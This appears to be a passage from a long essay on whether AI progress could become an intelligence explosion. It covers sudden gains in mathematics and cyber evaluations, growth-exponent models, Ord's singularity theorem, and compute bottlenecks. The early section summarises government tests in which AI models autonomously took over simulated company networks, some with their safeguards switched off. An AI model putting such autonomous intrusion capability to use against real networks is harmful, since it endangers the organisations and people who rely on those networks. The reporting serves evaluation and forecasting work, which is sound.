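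Complexity did not prevent any of this, but people had done much of the preparation. The expert committee that accepted the Yang–Mills proof complained that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work it relied on (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, November 2026). Like the first Atlantic flight, some of these proofs may have been sudden results of abilities and knowledge built up over years.

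Computer security changed almost as quickly. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, describes tests in April 2026 in which AI models tried to take over a simulated company network. This required 32 steps, which the institute estimated would take people 20 hours. Claude Mythos Preview, a model from Anthropic, was the first to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model completed 16. The network had no active defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty.

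By December the institute had a harder network, called Zero Energy. Its designers had planned for likely attacks and left no deliberate way in, according to the AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). It took five months to design, build and secure. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*, reported the results:

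| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The models had some advantages that a real attacker might lack. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that the institute had switched off the model's safeguards, that no security team was watching, and that a setup error gave the model a head start. Another outside evaluation, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, found that this model could exploit serious flaws in a range of targets but did not succeed against fully hardened ones. The two evaluators used different targets, so both results can be correct.

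Part of the suddenness comes from scoring a long task as a success or a failure. Suppose breaking into a network takes 32 steps, and failing any one of them ruins the attempt. A model that succeeds at each step 90 percent of the time will finish about 3 percent of its attempts. At 95 percent per step it will finish 19 percent, and at 99 percent per step, 72 percent. Real models can retry steps, so the actual figures will differ, but modest gains in reliability can still take a model from almost always failing to usually succeeding. That change matters to anyone defending a network, even if the underlying skill improved smoothly.

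To measure the underlying trend, the research group Epoch AI combined about fifteen security tests into one index in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). Most of the tests involved exploiting known flaws. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent interval of 3 to 13 months. In contrast, the Frontier Model Forum, the AI companies' industry body, maintained in *The AI Security Landscape* that frontier abilities "remain on trend". Epoch's estimate is more informative because it specifies a trend and measures the distance from it.

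Seven months would not count as even a moderate jump for AI Impacts, which required at least ten years. But that standard is very demanding when the earlier trend is already steep. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*, the AI Security Institute estimated in November 2025 that AI's security abilities were doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened its estimate to 4.7 months, and the newest models then went well beyond that trend too. It was still unclear whether these latest gains were a new trend or a single jump. At a doubling every eight months, ten years of progress would be a gain of more than 30,000 times. A field can therefore change dramatically within a year without this kind of historical study recording a jump.

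Epoch AI was less sure how much better Mythos Preview had become at finding unknown flaws. Reports of serious flaws from 21 organizations were 142 percent above their 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May. But Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in credits for using the model, so some of the increase may have come from spending more on the search. In curl, a heavily checked data-transfer program that earlier AI tools had already searched, the model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

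### What the fast cases have in common

Hurricane forecasting improved more gradually. AFP reported in *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (November 2026) that Google DeepMind's model makes three-day forecasts about as accurate, on average, as earlier models' two-day forecasts. Michael Lowry, in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (September 2026), found that the model had beaten official forecasts of storm paths by up to 30 percent at five days but had only matched them on storm strength. An extra day of warning is valuable, but it is a much smaller change than going from no successful break-ins to twelve out of twelve.

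The weather is complicated, but so are mathematics and computer networks. The fields differ more clearly in how people test new ideas.

| Task | Is the goal clear? | Is checking quick and cheap? | Does progress need new physical evidence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proving a stated theorem | Yes | Yes, if a computer can check the proof | No |
| Taking over a simulated network | Yes | Yes | No |
| Finding unknown software flaws | Mostly | Partly, because people must sort out false alarms | No |
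| Forecasting hurricanes | Yes | Yes for past storms, but new ones take time | Yes |
| Making denser chips | Yes | No, because someone has to make the chip | Yes |
| Making AI more useful in general | Partly | Only for some abilities | Mostly not, but training takes time and computing power |

When results are quick and easy to check, an AI can make many attempts and keep the ones that work. In the model by McNerney and colleagues, a complex design would still need as many attempts, but they would take far less time. Easy checking also simplifies training, because developers can automatically reward an AI for each correct answer. Epoch AI describes a related benefit in security, where an AI that can write a working exploit can confirm that a suspected flaw is real, leaving people fewer false alarms to investigate.

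Hurricane forecasting shows that a clear goal and quick checking are not enough for sudden gains. Developers can score a weather model against records of past storms within minutes, but they can't create more past storms to learn from. Small errors in measuring the atmosphere also grow as a forecast extends further ahead, and a forecaster who thinks faster still has to work with the measurements available.

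These are only a few cases, and people noticed the fast ones because they were fast. AI companies have also put far more effort into mathematics and programming than into most sciences. The comparison therefore only moderately supports the idea that testing matters more than complexity, but it is strong evidence against the simpler claim that complex fields never see sudden gains.

AI research resembles both groups. An AI can quickly check whether a new piece of code runs faster, and it can often test a training method on a small model. But it has no quick check for a model's overall usefulness, which is the problem Lambert described in post-training. Sudden gains are therefore more likely in the parts of AI research that have automatic tests than in judging which results matter.

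### One ability or a whole industry?

A sudden gain at one task may hardly affect how much an industry produces. AI Impacts estimated that Eli Whitney's cotton gin of 1793 put the amount of cotton a person could clean in a day 10 to 25 years ahead of trend. But Grace reports that American cotton production was already growing extremely fast and stayed on the same path afterward. People also kept using other methods to clean cotton for at least sixty years.

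An AI that finds more software flaws makes software safer only after programmers fix the flaws, test each repair and persuade users to install it. An attacker may need only one unrepaired flaw, so the same improvement in AI could have a sudden effect on attacks and a slower one on defence.

Mathematicians disagree with AI companies about what mathematics should produce. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (September 2026), Terence Tao and 24 other Fields Medalists accepted that AI could solve major problems, but said that the real goal was understanding. A computer can check a proof in minutes, while people may need years to understand it and use it in their own work.

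## When does self-improvement speed up, and when does it fade?

People built the AI systems that made fast gains in mathematics and computer security. An intelligence explosion would require AI to improve AI, and to get better at this faster than further improvements get harder to find. Economists and computer scientists have modeled these two effects with an equation in which a single exponent determines whether progress speeds up or fades.

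### The growth exponent

Let *A* be some measure of an AI system's ability, and suppose that AI does all the work of raising it. The simplest model is:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = kA^p$$

The left side is the rate at which ability rises. The constant *k* sets the overall pace, and *p*, the growth exponent, sets how strongly the rate depends on the system's current ability. Doubling that ability leaves the rate unchanged if *p* is 0, doubles it if *p* is 1, and quadruples it if *p* is 2.

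The effect is easiest to see in doubling times. To double, ability *A* has to grow by *A*, and it grows at a rate proportional to *A*^p, so the doubling time is proportional to *A*^(1−p). Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1−p) times as long as the one before. In the table, the first doubling always takes 12 months.

| *p* | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Second doubling | Time to grow about a thousandfold (10 doublings) | Does the model reach infinity? |
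|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 times | 24 months | 1,023 years | No |
| 0.5 | 1.41 times | 17 months | 75 years | No |
| 0.9 | 1.07 times | 12.9 months | 13.9 years | No |
| 1 | Equal | 12 months | 10 years | No |
| 1.1 | 0.93 times | 11.2 months | 7.5 years | After 15 years |
| 1.5 | 0.71 times | 8.5 months | 3.3 years | After 41 months |
| 2 | 0.5 times | 6 months | 2 years | After 24 months |

With *p* at 1.5, successive doublings take 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2 months and so on. Infinitely many of them add up to 12 ÷ (1 − 0.707), or about 41 months, at which point the model diverges. With *p* at 0.5, they take 12, 17, 24, 34 months and so on, and the total grows without limit.

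Below 1, progress fades because percentage growth keeps falling, but ability still rises without limit. Progress fades more severely in Chalmers's example of shrinking gains, where the total gain never exceeds about 21 percent. At exactly 1, growth is exponential, which can be fast or slow. In his second post on the singularity for CITP, a Princeton research centre, Felten gave the example of a savings account that pays 1 percent a year. It grows exponentially, but its owner never experiences a "wealth explosion".

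Economists have reduced Good's argument to the same choice. According to World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, Philippe Aghion and his colleagues represented the returns to a machine's existing capability with a single parameter. In their model, growth fades if returns decrease, and capability becomes infinite in finite time if they increase. Bostrom's fastest scenario, in which resistance to improvement falls as intelligence rises, is the case where *p* equals 2.

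### Building the exponent from research

The economist Charles Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, supplied the equation that most recent models use to estimate *p*. Many earlier models implied that a larger research workforce would bring permanently faster economic growth, which did not fit the record of industrialized countries. In the notation that Ord uses, Jones's equation is:

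$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta L^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta}$$

Here *A* is the level of technology, *L* is the number of researchers, and δ is the productivity of each one. The other two symbols stand for the obstacles they face:

- **Duplicated effort (λ, at most 1).** Two teams racing toward the same discovery achieve less than twice as much as one. If λ is 0.5, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only 1.41 times as fast.
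- **Ideas getting harder to find (β, above 0).** If β is 0.5, each doubling of technology divides the percentage growth that the same researchers can achieve by 1.41.

With a fixed number of researchers, the growth exponent is 1 − β, which is below 1, so progress fades. Technology can keep growing at a steady percentage rate only if the workforce keeps growing. If *L* grows by *n* percent a year, technology's growth rate settles at about λ*n*/β percent, so long-run growth in Jones's model depends on population growth.

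AI changes this because better technology can itself supply more researchers. Let *A* now be the efficiency of AI, or how much research work a given amount of compute can do, and let *C* be the compute available. If AI does all the research, then *L* = *CA*. Substituting this into Jones's equation gives:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta C^{\lambda} A^{1+\lambda-\beta}$$

If compute stays constant, the growth exponent is therefore:

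$$p = 1 + \lambda - \beta$$

In a later review, *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, Jones (2021) attributed increasing returns to the "nonrivalry" of ideas, meaning that one person's use of an idea does not prevent anyone else from using it. A more efficient algorithm can run on every chip at once, so one discovery raises the output of the whole AI workforce, while a discovery by a human researcher leaves the number of human researchers unchanged.

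The exponent exceeds 1 exactly when λ > β, or equivalently when r > 1, where r = λ/β is the returns to research. If research effort has been growing steadily, r is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative effort doubles. If r is 2, for example, efficiency quadruples when cumulative effort doubles, so AI has more than enough extra labour for the next, harder round of research.

Critics who expect AI research to fade have to show that β is greater than λ. Thorstad's claim that good ideas get harder to find isn't enough by itself, because it only requires β to be positive. Lambert observes that agents based on similar models tend to have similar ideas. If thousands of copies of one model duplicate each other's work more than people do, λ will be lower for AI than it was for human researchers.

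### Two quantities called "r"

Papers on this subject use the letter *r* in two ways. Ord uses it for the growth exponent, 1 + λ − β, while others use it for the ratio λ/β. Both quantities pass 1 at the same moment, but elsewhere they differ:

| λ | β | Returns to research, r = λ/β | Growth exponent, *p* = 1 + λ − β | Time to infinity if the first doubling takes 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 41 months |
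| 0.5 | 0.25 | 2 | 1.25 | 75 months |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | Never |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Never |

The first two rows have the same returns to research, yet the second takes almost twice as long to diverge. So r shows whether growth accelerates, but not how sharply. Confusing r with the growth exponent *p* can cause large errors. If *p* is 1.5, divergence takes 41 months. If 1.5 is instead r, the ratio λ/β, and λ is 0.5, then *p* is only about 1.17 and divergence takes 110 months.

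### What other technologies would imply

Measurements put r at roughly 5 for computer chips, whose density doubled about five times for each doubling of research effort. For other technologies, r looks much lower. In the model of inventors who change linked parts at random, doubling the number of attempts improves a typical industrial product's performance by only about a third of a doubling, so r is about a third. Even if machines of that kind could make the attempts themselves, and made them in proportion to their performance, progress would fade.

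Chips and typical industrial products therefore fall on opposite sides of r = 1. The comparison is rough, because the learning curves are based on units produced, not research. But it shows that complexity can determine whether self-improvement speeds up or fades, since more linked parts mean a lower r. It also shows that nobody can tell from first principles which side AI research is on. Estimates for AI software fall both above and below 1.

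Self-improvement can be fast at first even if it later fades. Suppose λ is 0.5 and β is 1, so r is only 0.5, and a fixed team of people would need 12 months to double AI's efficiency and seven years to raise it eightfold. If AI that does 100 times as much research work replaces them, progress is only ten times as fast at first because of duplication. The first three doublings then take about 1, 1.4 and 2 months. Each takes longer than the last, but the eightfold gain still takes less than five months.

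The acceleration comes from a single jump in the workforce, so this would not be an intelligence explosion. The example also assumes that 100 times as much labour is useful without extra chips for experiments.

### Felten's chess argument

Felten proposed a much more pessimistic equation. In the post for CITP, he plotted the Elo ratings of chess programs from the 1980s to 2018. A player rated 100 points above an opponent is expected to score about 64 percent of the points in their games. The ratings rose in almost a straight line for more than 30 years, even though computing power grew exponentially and the algorithms improved at a similar pace.

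Felten then asked what would happen if designing machines were like playing chess. A machine's performance as a designer would rise only with the logarithm of its intelligence:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} \propto \log A$$

Intelligence would then grow roughly like *T* log *T*, where *T* is time, which is barely faster than a straight line. *T* log *T* is only about seven times as large as *T* when *T* is 1,000, and about 14 times as large when *T* is a million. In terms of the growth exponent, Felten's equation gives growth only slightly faster than *p* = 0 does.

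From his knowledge of computational complexity theory, he found it "very plausible" that machine design works this way, but he did not claim to know it. He firmly concluded only that Good was not justified in using the word "unquestionably". He was right about that, because an equation with strongly diminishing returns is just as consistent with Good's premises as one that diverges.

Readers objected that the same progress in chess looks exponential on another scale, and in CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018), Felten agreed. Exponentiating the Elo rating gives a scale he called "ExpElo", which predicts the same game results. Chess programs had gained about 50 Elo points a year. On an exponential scale based on the standard Elo formula, their strength doubled about every 2.4 years.

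Felten still preferred Elo because it was not invented for an argument about AI. Chess officials had adopted it long before, and the US Chess Federation divides human players into classes 200 points wide. These are good reasons to rank chess players by Elo, but they don't show how much faster a machine with a higher rating would design its successor.

Suppose that computing power and better algorithms raise some input *X*, and a machine's rating as a designer is log *X*. If the speed of research is proportional to the rating, *X* grows like *T* log *T*, where *T* is time, as Felten calculated. But if every extra point on the rating multiplies the speed of research by the same factor, that speed is a power of *X*, because the exponential cancels the logarithm. If the power is 1, *X* grows exponentially. The chess record fits both assumptions, because its programs were playing chess, not designing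 chess programs.

### What should *A* measure?

One reader, Sami Liedes, went further and argued that we can only rank minds from worse to better, so any number we give them is arbitrary. Felten replied that this was arguably right for chess but not for tasks with a natural measure, such as the share of images a program misidentifies.

Felten developed this example in CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 4*. Suppose people misidentify 5 percent of images, and an AI's error rate halves every year. Until the AI overtakes them, people keep doing the job and the AI adds no value. One year after it overtakes them, it has eliminated half of the errors, and after two years three-quarters. The AI's value jumps and then levels off, even though its error rate improved at the same exponential pace throughout. A commenter asked whether a sudden step from "less useful than people" to "nearly perfect" was what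 a singularity meant. It could be, if the step came in many important tasks at about the same time, but neither Felten's model nor the comment gives a reason to expect that.

Economic models of AI avoid part of this problem by defining *A* as efficiency, which ties the scale directly to the feedback loop. But efficiency isn't the same as intelligence. Ord points out that even with unlimited compute, current methods might not master tasks whose results nobody can score automatically. An explosion in efficiency could therefore leave AI worse than people at some kinds of work.

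Ord finds that a literal singularity is easier to define than an acceleration, because it does not depend on whether one measures *A* or log *A*. If *A* grows exponentially, log *A* grows linearly, so the growth exponent is 1 for *A* and 0 for log *A*. But if *A* reaches infinity at a finite date, log *A* does too, on the same date.

The answer can depend on whether the scale used to measure progress has a ceiling. A machine that fails one task in 100 attempts 100 tasks per failure on average, and one that fails one in 1,000 attempts 1,000. If the failure rate reached zero, the average would be infinite, but the machine would only be perfectly reliable at those tasks. The evaluation group METR publishes a "time horizon" for AI, which measures how long the tasks it can complete would take a person. Ord thinks that, similarly, even an infinite time horizon would not mean infinite intelligence.

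### Faster than any exponential, but never infinite

In the simple equation with *A*^p, any growth that is faster than exponential also reaches infinity at a finite date. Ord shows that this is a peculiarity of the equation. Suppose each AI researcher contributes more when there are more researchers to learn from, and the contribution rises with the logarithm of their number. The equation is then:

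$$\frac{dA}{dt} = kA \log A$$

Now the logarithm of *A* grows exponentially. If *A* takes a year to rise from 10 to 100, it reaches 10,000 a year later and 100 million the year after that. *A* eventually overtakes every exponential but remains finite on every date. Kurzweil suggested this form in 2003, partly because he found it hard to see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge.

To find out whether any such equation diverges, one can add up the time that *A* takes to climb through each small interval. If the rate of improvement is *f*(*A*), the total time to reach infinity is:

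$$t^* = \int_{A_0}^{\infty} \frac{dA}{f(A)}$$

The model diverges only if this total is finite and *f*(*A*) stays above zero, since growth stops if *f*(*A*) reaches zero. The total is finite for *A*^1.001 but infinite for *A* log *A*. The economists Trammell and Korinek draw a similar distinction in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* between a "Type I" growth explosion, in which the growth rate rises without limit over time, and a "Type II" explosion, in which output becomes infinite at a finite date.

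With smooth equations like these, the gap between exponential growth and divergence is very narrow. It is much wider in models that account for real improvements coming in rounds.

### Generation time

When a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker, the sound rises in steps, because each increase has to travel through the air to reach the microphone. At a distance of 30 metres, each step lasts about a tenth of a second. Ord uses this example to explain that feedback between AI systems would also come in steps, though each might last months or years. The generation time is how long one full round takes.

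If *p* = 2, *k* = 1 and *A* starts at 1, the smooth version of the equation reaches infinity after exactly one year. Now suppose that AI can use its new ability only at the end of each year, when it adds *A*² to its existing ability. *A* then goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and, after five years, about 3.3 million. This growth is very fast, but *A* stays finite after any number of years because each year adds a finite amount.

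The same is true if rounds get shorter but never fall below some minimum length. For a model of this kind to diverge, two things must hold:

1. The lengths of all the rounds, added up for ever, come to a finite total.
2. Ability rises without limit as the number of rounds increases.

Ord calls this the singularity theorem. If the first condition fails, the rounds stay too long for infinitely many to fit in a finite time, however large the gain in each round. If the second fails, even infinitely many rounds cannot raise ability past some fixed level.

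Solomonoff's example, in which each doubling of computer speed halves the time until the next, meets both conditions:

$$2 + 1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{4} + \dots = 4 \text{ years}$$

The total time can be finite even if the rounds don't halve in length. If the first round takes a year and later ones take a quarter of a year, a ninth, a sixteenth and so on, the total is about 1.6 years. But if the later rounds take a half, a third, a quarter and so on, the total grows without limit, though slowly. A million rounds would take about 14 years. The roboticist Hans Moravec found, when he improved Solomonoff's model, that a quadratic speed-up from one generation to the next was enough to keep the total finite, but a linear one was not.

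Solomonoff's example leaves out the growing difficulty of chip research, but adding it makes little difference. If r is 5, as the history of chips suggests, and extra researchers never duplicate one another's work, each doubling takes 0.57 times as long as the last instead of half as long, and the total rises from 4 years to 4.7. The time it takes to build and equip a factory is a bigger problem for the example, because faster thinking can shorten the design work but can't get a factory running in a few minutes.

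Suppose a doubling can never take less than three months. The first four doublings take 3.75 years in total, and each later one takes three months. Growth then settles into a steady exponential instead of reaching infinity in a finite time, but after ten years computers would still be more than 500 million times as fast as at the start.

A literal singularity may matter little in practice, as two of Ord's examples show. In the first, round *n* takes 1/*n* of a year and multiplies *A* by 2^*A*. The rounds do not shorten fast enough to produce a singularity. In the second, the rounds shorten very slightly faster, and *A* reaches infinity even though round *n* adds only 1/*n* to it. Starting from 1, *A* reaches 2,048 in less than two years in the first model, and the next round produces a number with more than 600 digits. In the second, *A* takes about a century to reach infinity and is still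 only about 226 after 90 years. The first model is therefore a far greater concern for anyone worried about dangerous AI.

The theorem is therefore a strong reason to doubt any forecast that depends on growth becoming infinite at a particular date. But most people care more about whether doubling times could keep shrinking for a long time, and the theorem gives no reason to think they couldn't.

It also matters whether one measures doubling time or the length of a round. Doubling time depends on both the length of a round and the size of the gain. In the yearly example above, *A* rises from 1,806 to 3.3 million in the fifth round, which is nearly 11 doublings. The average doubling time is then about 34 days, although the round still takes a year. People looking only at doubling times might conclude that the process was about to diverge when it could not. They might also overlook the year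 between one new system and the next, which gives people time to test the system or stop.

### Where growth would level off

Ord expects any real process to depart from these equations before it reaches infinity. AI might run into the limits of its training data, of neural networks or of silicon chips. It could also stall much earlier because of some weakness in the system that started the process. The growth exponent doesn't account for these limits, so it can't show how much AI will improve in total. If *p* is 1.5 and the first doubling takes 12 months, AI with room for only three more doublings would become 16 times as capable in about 31 months and then stop improving.

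He suggests that the growth might pass through four phases:

1. People do the research, and ability grows at a steady exponential rate.
2. AI takes over more of the work and shortens each round, so the growth rate rises.
3. The rounds cannot get any shorter, and ability grows exponentially again, but much faster than before.
4. Ability approaches a ceiling and levels off.

Only the second phase counts as an intelligence explosion under the definition used here, though most of the gain might come in the third. In the example with a three-month minimum, growth accelerates for only the first four doublings, and the other 25 come at a steady rate. Christiano made a similar point in his comment for Princeton CITP. He agreed that growth rates could not rise forever, and asked whether the economy could still reach growth of 10 or 100 percent a year. He thought most people would call an increase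 that large a singularity.

Measurements can give only limited warning of which path AI is on. In the first table, *p* = 0.9 and *p* = 1.1 lead to opposite outcomes, but the second doubling takes 12.9 months at *p* = 0.9 and 11.2 months at *p* = 1.1. Existing measures of AI ability are too noisy to detect such a small difference reliably. The exponent can also change, as it did when human population growth slowed. Before that, the economist Michael Kremer found, the growth rate had been roughly proportional to the population, which corresponds to *p* = 2.

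For this reason, Ord regards a measured exponent above 1 as evidence for an explosion and one below 1 as evidence against it, but neither as proof. He would also look at how the exponent is changing and how much shorter the rounds can get. He suggests that governments might require leading laboratories to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and for the later stage in which a model learns from automatically checked answers. This is sensible because laboratories know how long their training runs take, whereas λ and β must be inferred from data that fit many combinations of the two.

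λ and β also belong to a model in which labour is the only input that research needs more of. The equation with *L* = *CA* treats a million AI researchers on a fixed stock of chips as a million useful researchers, although they would have to share those chips to run their experiments.

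## Can one slow step hold back all of AI research?

If AI researchers share a fixed stock of chips, their progress depends on how far extra thought can make up for a shortage of computing power. Economists have a standard formula for inputs that can only partly replace each other, and Brooks's limit is one case of it.

### From Brooks's limit to a general formula

Let *K* be the compute available for experiments and *L* the amount of research labour, whether it comes from people or AI. Set today's amount of each to 1. The pace of research, *Y*, is then:

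$$Y = \left[\alpha K^{\rho} + (1-\alpha)L^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}$$

The weight α is compute's share of importance today. If α is 0.5, an extra 1 percent of compute helps as much as an extra 1 percent of labour. The exponent ρ describes how easily one input replaces the other. Economists more often quote the elasticity of substitution, σ, and convert it with:

$$\rho = \frac{\sigma - 1}{\sigma}$$

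If researchers' pay rises by 1 percent relative to the price of compute, a company that minimizes its costs will use about σ percent more compute per researcher. When σ is above 1, ρ is positive and the two inputs are "substitutes", so enough labour can make up for a shortage of compute. When σ is below 1, ρ is negative and they are "complements", so research always needs both.

Now suppose that labour becomes unlimited while compute stays at 1. If ρ is negative, *L*^ρ shrinks to zero, and the pace of research can never exceed α^(1/ρ). With equal weights, this cap is 0.5^(1/ρ):

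| ρ | σ | Pace with 1,000 times as much labour | Highest possible pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 2.0× | 2× |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 4.9× | 5.7× |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 10× | 32× |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 18× | 1,024× |
| 0 | 1 | 32× | No cap |

When ρ is −1, the formula becomes 1 ÷ (0.5/*K* + 0.5/*L*). This is Amdahl's law for a job that is half accidental and half essential, and it gives Brooks's twofold limit. Brooks treated the amount of each kind of work as fixed, so time saved on coding could not reduce the amount of designing. The general formula drops that assumption. A researcher with more time to think might find an experiment that answers the same question using a tenth of the computing power, and a higher ρ means more such substitutions are possible.

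The cap also depends heavily on the weights. If ρ is −0.2, the cap is about 7.6 when compute has two-thirds of the weight, 32 when it has half, and 100,000 when it has a tenth. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues explain in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) that in a company that spends efficiently, an input's weight equals its share of the budget. They cite an estimate that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of training leading models. If compute accounted for the rest, the cap would be closer to 7.6 than to 32. But nobody knows ρ well enough to use these numbers as a forecast.

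### Can research speed up before it reaches the cap?

Research could still accelerate in a burst if its pace is capped, but the burst may be much smaller than the cap suggests, because ideas also get harder to find. Suppose that λ is 1 and β is 0.25, so the returns to research, *r*, are 4, well above the threshold for an explosion. Suppose also that AI labour rises in step with AI efficiency, compute stays fixed, the weights are equal and ρ is −0.2.

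| AI efficiency | Growth rate if only labour mattered | Growth rate with fixed compute |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 5.6 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 32 | 1.9 |
| 1,000 | 178 | 1.9 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 1.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 32,000 | 0.7 |

Research effort could in principle rise 32-fold in this example, yet the growth rate never quite doubles.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, derive the general conditions for growth that keeps accelerating without limit. In terms of λ and β, they are:

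- **If σ is above 1,** λ must exceed β, which is the same as *r* > 1. Fixed compute doesn't change the condition.
- **If σ is exactly 1,** λ multiplied by labour's weight must exceed β. With equal weights, *r* has to be above 2.
- **If σ is below 1,** β must be negative, which means that ideas get easier to find as technology advances.

Whitfill and Wu consider the last condition fairly implausible, because a fixed group of human researchers could then cause an explosion without help from AI. Their result makes σ as important as *r*. The middle case also shows that compute can prevent an explosion without imposing a cap, because labour is only part of what research needs.

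### What the laboratories' spending shows

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ from the choices of four AI companies: OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and China's DeepSeek. Their 27 observations each cover one company in one year between 2014 and 2024. Computing became far cheaper relative to researchers' pay over this period. The more the companies shifted from people to chips in response, the higher σ should be.

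They ran the calculation in two ways. The simpler one measures compute as the total number of operations researchers can run. The other counts how many experiments a company could run at nearly the size of its largest models, because a method that works on a small model may fail on a big one.

| Observations used | σ between compute and labour | σ between frontier-size experiments and labour |
|---|---|---|
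| All 27 | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onward | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| All 27, with compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |

The two methods give opposite answers because the prices they use moved in opposite directions. Raw computing became cheaper, and companies bought so much more that its share of their research spending grew, as you would expect if chips were a good substitute for people. But models grew faster than prices fell, so a frontier-size experiment became more expensive. By the second measure, companies were spending a growing share of their money on something whose price was rising, presumably because they couldn't do without it.

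A negative σ makes no sense in the model, but the main estimate of −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers would bring no progress without extra frontier-size experiments. Whitfill and Wu describe their robustness checks as qualitatively similar to the main results, which is slightly generous, because in one check the first method's estimate falls from above 1 to 0.89. With equal weights, a σ of 0.89 implies a cap of roughly 300 times today's pace.

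The weakest part of the data is research compute, which the companies rarely disclose. Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. This makes the number of frontier-size experiments the same for every company in every year, although that number is one of the two inputs they are studying. They acknowledge that the second estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio changed over time.

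Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, cite an estimate for the same year that puts experiments at 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute and final training runs at 10 percent, a ratio of nine to one instead of one to three. They call the findings on σ inconclusive, which is fair. They would like laboratories to give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute and compare the teams' progress. An easier option is to ask managers how much faster they would advance with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

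### Can better thinking replace experiments?

Tom Davidson's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) responds to an objection from Epoch AI. Epoch argued that if the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in AI research were similar to that in American manufacturing, about 0.7, a software explosion would end before efficiency had risen tenfold. Davidson calculates that, with this elasticity, research could never run more than about six times as fast as today. Estimates from across the economy put ρ, a parameter derived from the elasticity, between −1.2 and −0.15, which would cap research at about 2 to 100 times today's speed.

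Davidson doubts that such estimates apply to AI research. They typically come from cases in which the ratio of labour to capital varied by a factor of about two, while an explosion would change it by many thousands. This is a good reason to distrust Epoch's figure, but it gives no reason to expect a higher one. His other arguments do:

- **Time to reorganize.** Over longer periods, estimates of ρ rise toward zero, perhaps because companies invent production methods that suit the inputs they have. Fast-thinking AI researchers might reorganize their work within days or weeks.
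- **Better workers.** The estimates describe what happens when a company hires more workers, not more intelligent ones. Eight AI researchers gave a median guess that progress would be six times as fast if all their colleagues were as good as the best.
- **Cheaper experiments.** If algorithms become twice as efficient, a laboratory can run twice as many experiments at the same level of ability.
- **Alternative routes.** Researchers could improve the software around a model, stop failing experiments early or learn more from small trials. Compute has to hold back all of these routes to stop progress, not just one.

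The strongest reply is to the point about more efficient experiments. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) note that better algorithms make experiments and frontier training runs more efficient in the same proportion. If researchers need experiments close to frontier size, greater efficiency therefore lets them run bigger experiments, but not more of them.

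Davidson answers that researchers may be able to learn what they need from ever smaller experiments, and that training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI compute for a decade without slowing algorithmic progress. This history is evidence against a rigid limit, but it is weaker evidence about individual companies, which could have kept enough compute for their own tests. By an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, OpenAI could have run the equivalent of 900 experiments in 2024, each one-hundredth the size of all its final training runs combined.

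Small experiments can also mislead. Chan and colleagues give the example of the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. It brings large gains when developers train with a lot of compute but fairly small gains otherwise, so researchers who could run only small experiments might have underrated it. But developers already use much smaller models to predict how large ones will perform, and AI might get better at this. Chan and colleagues call the evidence on compute "mixed".

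The history of algorithms is a further problem for Davidson's case. Cunningham and colleagues cite research in which algorithmic progress multiplied pretraining efficiency by 2.5 a year at frontier scale but only 1.5 at small scale. Some of what looks like progress in software may therefore have depended on growing training runs. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concedes that if algorithms would improve only half as fast without growth in training compute, the estimate of *r* should be halved too, which "could very plausibly block a software intelligence explosion".

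Davidson's best guess is that ρ lies between −0.2 and 0. He bases this range largely on his judgment, after talking to AI researchers, that a maximum speed-up below 10 times is implausible and one below 30 times is somewhat implausible. He thinks that with ρ in this range, compute would matter little until AI labour had grown about 100,000-fold. But the formula already gives a noticeable difference when AI labour has grown a thousandfold: research runs 10 times as fast if ρ is −0.2 and 32 times as fast if it is 0.

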